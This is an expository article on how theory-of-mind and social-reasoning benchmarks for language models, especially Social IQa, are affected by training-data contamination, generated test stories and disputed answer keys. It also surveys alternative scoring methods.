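An altered story keeps the outline of the original, so a model that knows the original still has an advantage. To remove that advantage, researchers need questions that can't have been in the training data. Social IQa's development set was held out in 2019, meaning that nobody trained on its items, but it has been online with its answers ever since, along with the training items. Psychologists published the Sally-Anne test, a classic false-belief story, in 1985, and textbooks and lecture notes have retold it many times, usually with the solution.

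Earlier exposure to test questions can raise a model's score in several ways. For example, a model may answer "squeeze into the elevator" because it has memorised the question with its answer. Such memorisation doesn't help with new questions.

A model may instead have learned a type of story. If its training data included hundreds of versions of the Sally-Anne test, it can answer a new one about Priya and a passport by following the usual pattern. To prevent this, a new question has to change the plot as well as the names and objects.

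Developers may have trained a model on a benchmark's own training set, as UNICORN's developers did with Social IQa. The model would keep this advantage on new items written by the same crowdworkers.

### Looking for copies in the training data

The most common check looks for sequences of words that occur both in a test item and in the training data. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four versions of it on seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. Their 13 benchmarks included Social IQa. The method works roughly as follows:

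1. Join each question to its correct answer and split the text into tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads.
2. Search the training data for every run of eight tokens in the item.
3. Score the item from 0 to 1 by how much of it the matches cover, and flag it if the score is above a threshold.
4. Compare the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark with its accuracy on the unflagged, or clean, items.

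The difference in step 4 is the estimated gain from contamination. If $s$ is the share of flagged items and $A$ stands for accuracy, then

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{clean}} = s\,(A_{\text{flagged}} - A_{\text{clean}})$$

On Social IQa, Singh and colleagues flagged up to about half of the items but found no meaningful gain for any of the seven models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a similar check that Meta ran on its Llama 3 models. The last column of the table shows how much better the largest model did on flagged items than on clean ones, calculated with the formula.

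| Benchmark | Items flagged | Gain, 8B model | Gain, 70B | Gain, 405B | Flagged minus clean, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 63% | 2.0 points | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 30% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 14.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 | 16.8 |

Contamination seems to have added only two or three points to these models' Social IQa scores. This may be an overestimate, because for each benchmark Meta chose the threshold that gave the largest significant gain. If contamination raised o3's score of 82.9% by a similar amount, o3 would still score about 80% without it.

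The much larger gains on HellaSwag and PIQA may come from familiar phrases rather than memorised items. Testers usually score these benchmarks by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each option. Singh and colleagues suspect that if a phrase from the correct option appeared anywhere in the training data, that option becomes more probable. This would fit Gopher's results, since the model did well on both benchmarks when given only the options.

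Matching the words of test items against training data can flag items the model never saw. "What will Alex want to do next?" is only about eight tokens, so a match may show only that the training data contains the same question about a different Alex. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported that in a quarter of its benchmarks, more than half the items were flagged as possible copies, with almost no effect on most scores. The paper left open whether the check had flagged too many items or whether seeing copies hardly improves scores.

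A copy of a test question may not include the answer. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) separated questions found with their answers from questions found without them. On one benchmark, Llama 65B got 65% right when the answer was included, 49% when it was not, and 64% when no match for the question was found. Seeing a question without its answer apparently doesn't help much.

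But the check can also miss contamination. Most methods look for exact copies and overlook paraphrases and translations, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out. Undetected paraphrases stay among the items labeled clean and raise their score, so the estimated gain from contamination is too small. Matching also can't detect whether a model was trained on Social IQa's training set, because those items describe different events from the test items.

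### Checking without the training data

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, because the developers keep it secret. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) mentions another method, which is to ask a model to complete an item word for word. But a model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question, and it may correctly complete a predictable sentence it has never read. A third method tests whether a model gives the items a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that current methods that work without the training data don't detect contamination accurately.

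Newer models may have seen more benchmark questions in training than older ones. On a tax-law benchmark, *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) estimated contamination at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 85.7%, but Gemini 3 Pro is also a stronger model, so contamination may not explain its higher score.

Researchers can also compare a model's score on the old items with its score on new ones. *ConStat* (2024) does this with reworded items, with new items of the same kind and with other benchmarks for the same skill. If rewording lowers the score, the model probably remembered the wording. InternLM-2-7B, a small open model, scored an estimated 3.4 points too high on ARC, based on ConStat's comparison with new items. The estimate from reworded items was only 0.9 points, which could be chance.

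Social IQa's test answers aren't public, so comparing a model's scores on the development and test sets would be an unusually good check for memorisation. The same workers wrote both sets, so a model that had memorised the development answers should do worse on the test set. BERT-large, which was pre-trained before the dataset existed, scored 66.0% on the development set and 64.5% on the test set. A gap of a point or two is therefore normal, and a much larger one would suggest memorisation. The GPT-4 and o1-preview scores given earlier are for the development set, so this comparison would also need their test scores.

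### ExploreToM: searching for stories that defeat a model

Some researchers use only new items. ToMBench consists of items written from scratch, according to a survey by Chen and colleagues, but these are no longer unseen once a model has been trained on them. A program can instead generate new stories for every model.

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, built such a program, ExploreToM:

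1. A language model invents a setting, with characters, rooms, objects and containers that belong together. ToMi picks objects and containers separately, so it can produce implausible pairs.
2. A program combines actions into plots. People enter and leave rooms, move things, change them (by salting an apple, for example) and talk in private or in public. Someone may also watch in secret, or miss what happens while looking at a phone.
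3. A search extends the plots three actions at a time and concentrates on those where the model being tested gives the most wrong answers.
4. A language model can then turn a plot into natural prose. Sclar and colleagues evaluate models on the bare plots, because the rewriting sometimes makes an answer unclear.

The program also works out the correct answers by updating a record, after each action, of what is true, what each person believes and what each person thinks the others believe. When Beth leaves the kitchen, the people in the kitchen know that she has gone, but people who were elsewhere still think she is there. A human reader's answers matched the program's 99% of the time on bare plots and 89% of the time on rewritten stories.

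In step 3, the search gives each unfinished plot $s$ a cost and prefers plots with a low one:

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$$

The first term, $g(s)$, is the model's accuracy on questions about the plot so far. The second term is a penalty of at most 0.1 for plots that are unlikely to end up with the required number of people and actions. If the model gets every question about a plot wrong, the two terms add up to at most 0.1, so the search keeps extending that plot.

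Sclar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o with 18 sets of allowed actions. Llama's accuracy averaged about 30% and was 0% on its worst set. GPT-4o averaged about 38%, with a low of 9%, and reached 77% when people could only come and go and chat in private.

#### What selection does to the scores

A model will score badly on stories chosen because it fails on them. Suppose it answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a tester builds a new test from the 100 it got wrong. The model will score 0% on that test, although its ability hasn't changed. ExploreToM's search is less extreme, but it lowers scores in the same way.

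Sclar and colleagues also gave each model stories that the search had selected to be hard for the other two, to see how much of the difficulty carried over.

| Search selected stories against | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 68% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 61% | 32% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68% | 74% | 30% |

GPT-4o scored 7 to 13 points higher on stories selected to be hard for another model than on those selected to be hard for GPT-4o itself. These scores probably still understate how well it would do on unselected stories, since a plot that is hard for one model is often hard for another. The sample also includes second-order questions, which played no part in the search. That may be one reason GPT-4o's 61% is so far above its 38% average.

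Random plots would also be a poor test. When Sclar and colleagues generated random plots from ToMi's three actions, more than two thirds had no question whose answer depended on whose belief it was about. A reader could answer every question about those plots just by keeping track of the facts. A fairer method would choose plots in which people's beliefs differ, without looking at any model's answers.

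Many of the failures in the selected stories don't involve differing beliefs. GPT-4o got 58% of questions right when the answer depended on whom the question was about, but only 37% when everyone in the story would have given the same answer. To answer the second kind, a model only needs to keep track of what happened. ExploreToM's low scores therefore reflect trouble tracking events at least as much as trouble with other people's beliefs.

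Generated stories can also have new predictable patterns, such as the shortcuts that Zhong and colleagues found in ExploreToM. Sclar and colleagues published the ExploreToM stories in December 2024 and tested only models from 2023 and 2024. Current models may have trained on those stories, so a fair test would require generating new ones.

### StorySim: controlled stories with random filler

Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, don't select stories by whether a model fails. Their program, StorySim, fixes a few events and fills in the rest at random. A typical story takes four steps:

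1. Choose eight characters, a map of six connected places and a length of 100 events.
2. Fix the events that matter. Bob and Alice meet in one room, Bob sees Alice go to a second room, and later she moves to a third without his knowledge.
3. Fill the other events with random moves by the remaining characters, who can only go from one place to a neighbouring one.
4. Turn each event into a short sentence and ask where Bob thinks Alice is.

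The answer is the second room. Testers can vary one part of the plan at a time, so they can also check what kind of mistake a model makes.

In the first experiment, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 100% on a copy of the Sally-Anne test with five events. On random stories of the same length, they scored 75% and 87%. Getachew and Saparov conclude that the Sally-Anne test is no longer a good test of theory of mind.

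That seems right, but the size of the drop doesn't tell us how much familiarity had helped. The stories are equally long, but the random ones may be harder, since they involve people moving between numbered rooms instead of a toy on a bed. The drop combines the two effects:

$$S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}} = F + D$$

$F$ is the advantage of knowing the old story, and $D$ is the extra difficulty of the new one. To estimate $D$, testers need to give both kinds of story to people who are equally unfamiliar with both. If these people scored 95% on the Sally-Anne test and 85% on the random stories, $D$ would be about 10 points. Familiarity would then account for about 15 points of GPT-4's 25-point drop and about 3 points of DeepSeek-R1's 13-point drop. Without this comparison, a drop on new items fits the pattern view and the ability view equally well.

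#### Tracking minds, people and objects

StorySim also allows a comparison in which the events stay the same and only the question changes. Getachew and Saparov generated 100 stories of 100 events and asked for the same location in different ways:

- Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?
- When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did Alice go?
- The second question again, in a version of the story with objects in place of people.

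Most models did better on questions about where Alice went than on questions about beliefs. The exceptions were GPT-4, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1. Every model except GPT-4 also did better at tracking people than objects. Getachew and Saparov infer that models have more trouble with mental states than with events.

However, some of the gap may come from the difficulty of finding the right sentence among 100. A reader asked where Alice went when the three were together knows which event to look for, but a reader asked the belief question has to work that out.

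A 2026 revision of the paper added newer models. They rarely answered the belief question correctly after missing the events question, except for GPT-5.4, which did so on 10 of the 19 stories where it missed the events question. If both questions require the same tracking, GPT-5.4 must have been able to follow those ten stories, unless it was guessing. It may have misread the events question.

#### Which mistakes the models made

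A model's wrong answer was often the first place where the two characters had met. Getachew and Saparov call this the first common location heuristic, which ignores everything that happened afterwards, including the move that Bob saw.

In the 2025 version, DeepSeek-R1 did better when more time passed between the move Bob saw and the one he missed, which Getachew and Saparov took as evidence of a bias towards recent events. But much of the improvement came from DeepSeek-R1 reaching its length limit less often. It would list the events one by one, lose its place and start again until it hit the limit. After testing six models for the revision, Getachew and Saparov no longer found significant evidence of a recency bias.

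GPT-4 most often failed by replying that the story didn't contain enough information. This reply and running out of space both lower a model's score on new stories, though neither shows that the model misunderstands what a character believes.

### New stories on an old pattern

Current models do well on new stories that are short and follow a known pattern. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a booklet of illustrated stories that psychologists use to test theory of mind. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote new stories modelled on the booklet, and people checked and corrected them. In 399 of the 591 stories, the text contains everything a reader needs. The scores are story accuracies, the stricter measure proposed with ToMi.

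Given only the text of these stories, GPT-4o scored 78.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93.2%. People scored 76.1%. GPT-4o is older than the model that wrote the stories, so it can't have memorised them. It may still have been familiar with this type of story, because each new one follows an example from the booklet. These scores also compare models only with people. To tell whether the models do worse on the new stories, we would need their scores on the original booklet.

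In the hardest stories, one character is mistaken about what another wants. For example, Leo tells his mother that he wants a robot instead of a race car, but she doesn't hear him. She buys the robot anyway because the cars have sold out, and the reader has to explain why Leo is surprised. Claude Opus 4.7 got 57% of these stories right and GPT-5.4 got 48%, but people got only 25%, so the models' low scores aren't clear evidence of a weakness. The human sample was probably small, but a score that low suggests that the stories are very hard or that some of the expected answers are debatable.

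## Are the marked answers right?

A benchmark's expected answers can be plainly wrong as well as debatable. Wrong answers are easy to identify in arithmetic. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports label errors in fifteen benchmarks, including a problem in which Jake brings 6 balloons to a park and then buys 3 more there. The question asks how many he brought, and the marked answer is 9 when it should be 6.

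Social questions rarely allow such a proof. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish among careless labels like Jake's, unclear instructions, and questions on which careful readers disagree. Their example of such a disagreement is whether someone who ate a burrito ate a sandwich. Readers can disagree just as much about how someone will feel after a setback.

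### How Social IQa's key came about

Sap and colleagues settled the key by vote, with five workers deciding each development and test item. Three votes are enough for a majority, so chance can decide a close question. Suppose 60% of all workers would choose one option and 40% would choose another. The chance that five random workers give the more popular option a majority is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k}\approx 0.68$$

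The marked answer would be the less popular one for about a third of such items, but for only 6% if workers split 80 to 20.

Sap and colleagues measured human accuracy by having three new workers answer 900 development items and 900 test items. The workers matched the key on 86.9% of the development items and 84.4% of the test items. Each figure has a standard error of a little over one percentage point, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

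These percentages measure how often one group of workers agrees with another. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) object to saying that people are wrong on the items where the groups disagree, since the answer key also came from people. They think it is more accurate to say that human judgement varies on those items.

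A model could score above the human level without understanding people better than humans do. Bowman and Dahl point out that people give their own opinion, while a trained model can learn to predict the most common label. If 70% of people would call Robin "grateful" and the key follows the majority, people match the key 70% of the time, while a model that always predicts the most common answer matches it every time.

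Knowing what most people would say is a social skill too. But a model trained on 33,410 items from the same process could also learn these workers' habits, such as a preference for the most cheerful option. Such habits could account for part of UNICORN's 83.2% on the test set, which is just below the human 84.4%.

### Rating the options one at a time

In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) looked for doubtful marked answers in 125 development-set questions from Social IQa and 125 from CommonsenseQA. Five people rated how plausible each option was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and each person saw only one option per question. If the marked answer is right, it should get the highest average rating.

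In each dataset, an option other than the marked answer got the highest average rating in 28 of the 125 items (22.4%). In a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 30%. When Palta and colleagues read these items, the most common problems they found were ambiguity and options that didn't fit the question. They also read an equal number of other items and found no prominent problem in most of them.

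Some of the disputed items are broken. In one, Skylar goes back to check whether the stove is off, and the question is what Skylar needs to do before this. The options are "anxious", "good" and "needed to have turned on the toaster".

Other items have more than one good answer. In one, Ash "redeemed themselves after retaking the test they failed", and the question is how Ash will feel as a result.

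| Option | Five ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| Accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| Proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

"Proud" has the highest average, but it isn't the marked answer. Someone who had dreaded failing again would mostly feel relieved, and someone who had studied hard for the retest would feel accomplished or proud. We can't tell from the story which of these describes Ash, and Ash could easily feel all three.

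The ratings don't settle which answer is right either. Without the one rater who gave "relieved" a 2, its average would be 4.75, almost the same as for "proud". A model that chose "proud" would lose the point, but we wouldn't learn whether it understands Ash.

Palta and colleagues also had people and nine language models answer the items in the usual multiple-choice format. At least five people voted on each item, with five more votes if no option led by two or more. The table shows how often the choice matched Social IQa's answer key.

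| Who answered | Disputed items | Other items | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7% | 87.6% | 80.9% |
| Yi 34B | 61.5% | 94.4% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 81.7% |
| Average of nine models | 53.8% | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| People, by vote | 71.2% | 94.4% | 89.1% |

The percentages are consistent with 26 disputed items and 89 others, excluding ten that were probably used as examples in the prompts. GPT-4's answers differed from the marked ones on 12 of the disputed items and 9 of the others. More than half of its apparent mistakes were therefore on the disputed items, which made up less than a quarter of the total, and some of those answers may have been as good as the marked ones.

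But 22.4% is too high an estimate of the share of wrong keys, because people who saw all the options together still chose the marked answer on 71.2% of the disputed items. The ratings and the vote both differed from the key on only about 6.5% of all items, and the vote alone did so on about 11%.

If the pattern view is right, models trained on a dataset should agree with its key even where the key is wrong. Palta and colleagues' results are a rough test of this. On about 20 Social IQa items, the new vote went against the key or was nearly tied. The nine models matched the key on an average of 54% of these items, but matched the new vote on only 29%. They may have learned the published answers. However, Palta and colleagues chose these items because of the new vote, so in some cases the new voters may have been unusual, and the models would have been right to match the key.

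### What wrong keys do to a score

If a share $w$ of the keys is wrong, a reasoner that always finds the best answer scores

$$S = 1 - w$$

If 6.5% of the keys were wrong, a perfect reasoner would score 93.5%, and if 11% were wrong, it would score 89%. If all the disputed keys were wrong, it would score 77.6%. People score higher than that, so many of the disputed items must be more like Ash's, with two or more about equally good answers.

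On a tied item, a sound reasoner matches the key about half the time. If a share $t$ of the items has two equally good answers and the other keys are right, its expected score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{t}{2}$$

With $t$ at 22.4%, this gives 88.8%, close to the scores people get. On these assumptions, a model that scores 89% on Social IQa may have no room to improve.

Ties can also make a sound reasoner look brittle. Suppose a tester renames Ash, and this trivial change is enough to tip the reasoner from "relieved" to "proud". If its choices on tied items are as good as random, half of them will differ between the two versions, which is 11% of all its answers. If the tester gives credit only when both versions are right, the score falls from 88.8% to

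$$0.776 + 0.224 \times 0.25 \approx 0.832$$

or 83.2%, although the reasoner understood every story both times.

Wrong marked answers lower scores even more when credit requires answering several questions about one situation correctly. With 11% of the marked answers wrong, scattered at random, a perfect reasoner would be marked right on all five questions about a situation only 56% of the time ($0.89^5$).

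A model that has learned the annotators' habits can gain from the same errors. Suppose it finds the best answer on 90% of the items with a sound key, and it has also learned to predict the marked answer on the 11% with a wrong one. Its score is

$$0.9 \times 0.89 + 0.11 \approx 0.91$$

The perfect reasoner scores 89%, so the trained model would rank above it despite choosing the best answer only 80% of the time.

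Kejriwal and colleagues measured how much noisy labels affect performance estimates. In one test, 244 crowdworkers relabelled 2,000 sentences from ComVE, a benchmark that asks whether statements such as "He drinks apple" are plausible. Disagreement between labellers shifted ChatGPT's estimated performance by more than 4%. On another benchmark, about subjects such as camping and dental cleaning, disagreement shifted estimates of human performance by almost 10%. Neither benchmark is mainly about people, so the effect on Social IQa could be larger or smaller.

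### Removing the disputed items

The simplest remedy is to drop the doubtful items. On the undisputed Social IQa items, GPT-4 scored 4.5 points below people instead of 7.4, and Yi 34B scored the same as people. The comparison still favours people, because several of them voted on each item while each model answered alone.

Checking items by hand is expensive. Palta and colleagues spent $1,052 on 250 items. At that rate, checking Social IQa's whole development set would cost about $8,000.

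Song and Park (2026) try to reduce the work of reviewing items by hand in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*. They replace an item's wrong options with city names, which should make the right answer obvious. If models still don't choose it, a person reviews the item. This method would probably flag the item about Skylar's stove, where no option answers the question. It would miss the item about Ash's retest, because the marked answer, "relieved", is easy to choose over city names.

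Removing questions that people disagree on also changes what the benchmark measures. These questions often concern mixed feelings or unclear motives, which are an important part of social reasoning. Without them, the answer key would be more reliable, but the benchmark would mostly test obvious cases.

### Scoring against the spread of human answers

Testers can instead keep the disagreement and score how well a model reproduces it. Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, wrote 101 questions about details that everyday sentences leave out, such as why someone is putting cheese on a pizza. They collected 100 short answers to each question from people, and many answers from each model. The scoring has three steps:

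1. Group the human answers by meaning, so that "kettle" and "teapot" count as one answer.
2. Assign each of the model's answers to one of these groups.
3. Compare the share of human answers in each group, $P(x)$, with the model's share, $Q(x)$.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

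Suppose 50% of people say Ash will feel proud, 40% say relieved and 10% say accomplished. A model that gives these answers in the same proportions has a divergence of 0. A model that gives "proud" 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time has a divergence of about 0.61. If "proud" were the marked answer, ordinary scoring would mark both models' most common answer correct.

On the 46 test questions, GPT-4 had a divergence of 0.66 when given no examples, while a new group of 30 people had 0.06. But GPT-4 may have known the less common answers and rarely given them. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) suspect that training models to follow instructions pushes them towards a single answer. If so, a high divergence could reflect how a model samples its answers as much as what it knows about people.

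This method needs far more data than an answer key. Cheng and colleagues paid 15 cents per answer, so 100 answers to every question in Social IQa's development set would cost about $29,000. Grouping the answers to one question by hand can take ten minutes. Their automatic version is faster and agrees fairly well with human scoring (a correlation of about 0.73). They left social questions for future work, so we don't yet know how well the method handles answers about feelings and motives.

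### Graded judgements and free answers

An easier option is to ask how plausible an inference is instead of whether it is right. *SocialNLI* (Deo, Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) did this for 1,400 inferences about dialogue from the TV series *Friends*, most of it involving sarcasm or irony. People rated each inference from 0% to 100% true. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was only 0.15, and the correlation with DeepSeek-V3's was slightly negative.

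These results are weak evidence that the models misread the conversations. Each model had to write one argument for the inference and one against it, rate both and combine the ratings by a formula, so the errors may have come from any of these steps. Each inference also had few human ratings, and most ratings were high, both of which make a strong correlation harder to achieve.

Graded judgements are also easy to sway. In a follow-up study, *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) showed people options from 50 Social IQa questions along with arguments written by GPT-4o. An argument against the marked answer lowered its average rating by 1.39 points on the five-point scale. When each option came with an argument in its favour, the marked answer's lead over a wrong one shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03. People's ratings evidently depend on which circumstances they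 think of.

Models can also answer in their own words, so they don't have to choose between three poor options. But someone then has to decide which answers are acceptable, and the grader can be wrong just as an answer key can. In *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) describe EmotionQueen, a benchmark in which GPT-4 wrote the users' statements and also graded the replies. They warn that such a test may be circular, since a reply could score well for resembling what GPT-4 would have written.

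### Whose common sense?

All of these methods depend on who gives the human answers. Nguyen and colleagues had 2,046 people in the United States judge 4,407 statements, including 697 from ATOMIC, the database behind Social IQa. For each statement, participants said whether they agreed and whether they thought most others would. The researchers scored each statement by how much people agreed about it and how well they predicted the majority view. Scores from two random halves of the participants had a correlation of only 0.60. People also agreed less about social life than about the physical world. But many of the statements were aphorisms or political claims, which probably divide people more than a question about spilled food.

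Differences between countries could add to this. Cheng and colleagues give the example of boiling water, which suggests tea or cooking to some people and killing germs to those without clean water. Parks and colleagues similarly argue that two human tests of emotional intelligence that researchers have given to language models assume Western norms for showing emotion.

None of these studies had people outside the United States answer Social IQa's questions. Palta and colleagues recruited only people in the United States with at least an undergraduate degree, so we can't infer from their 22.4% how often people elsewhere would reject the marked answer.
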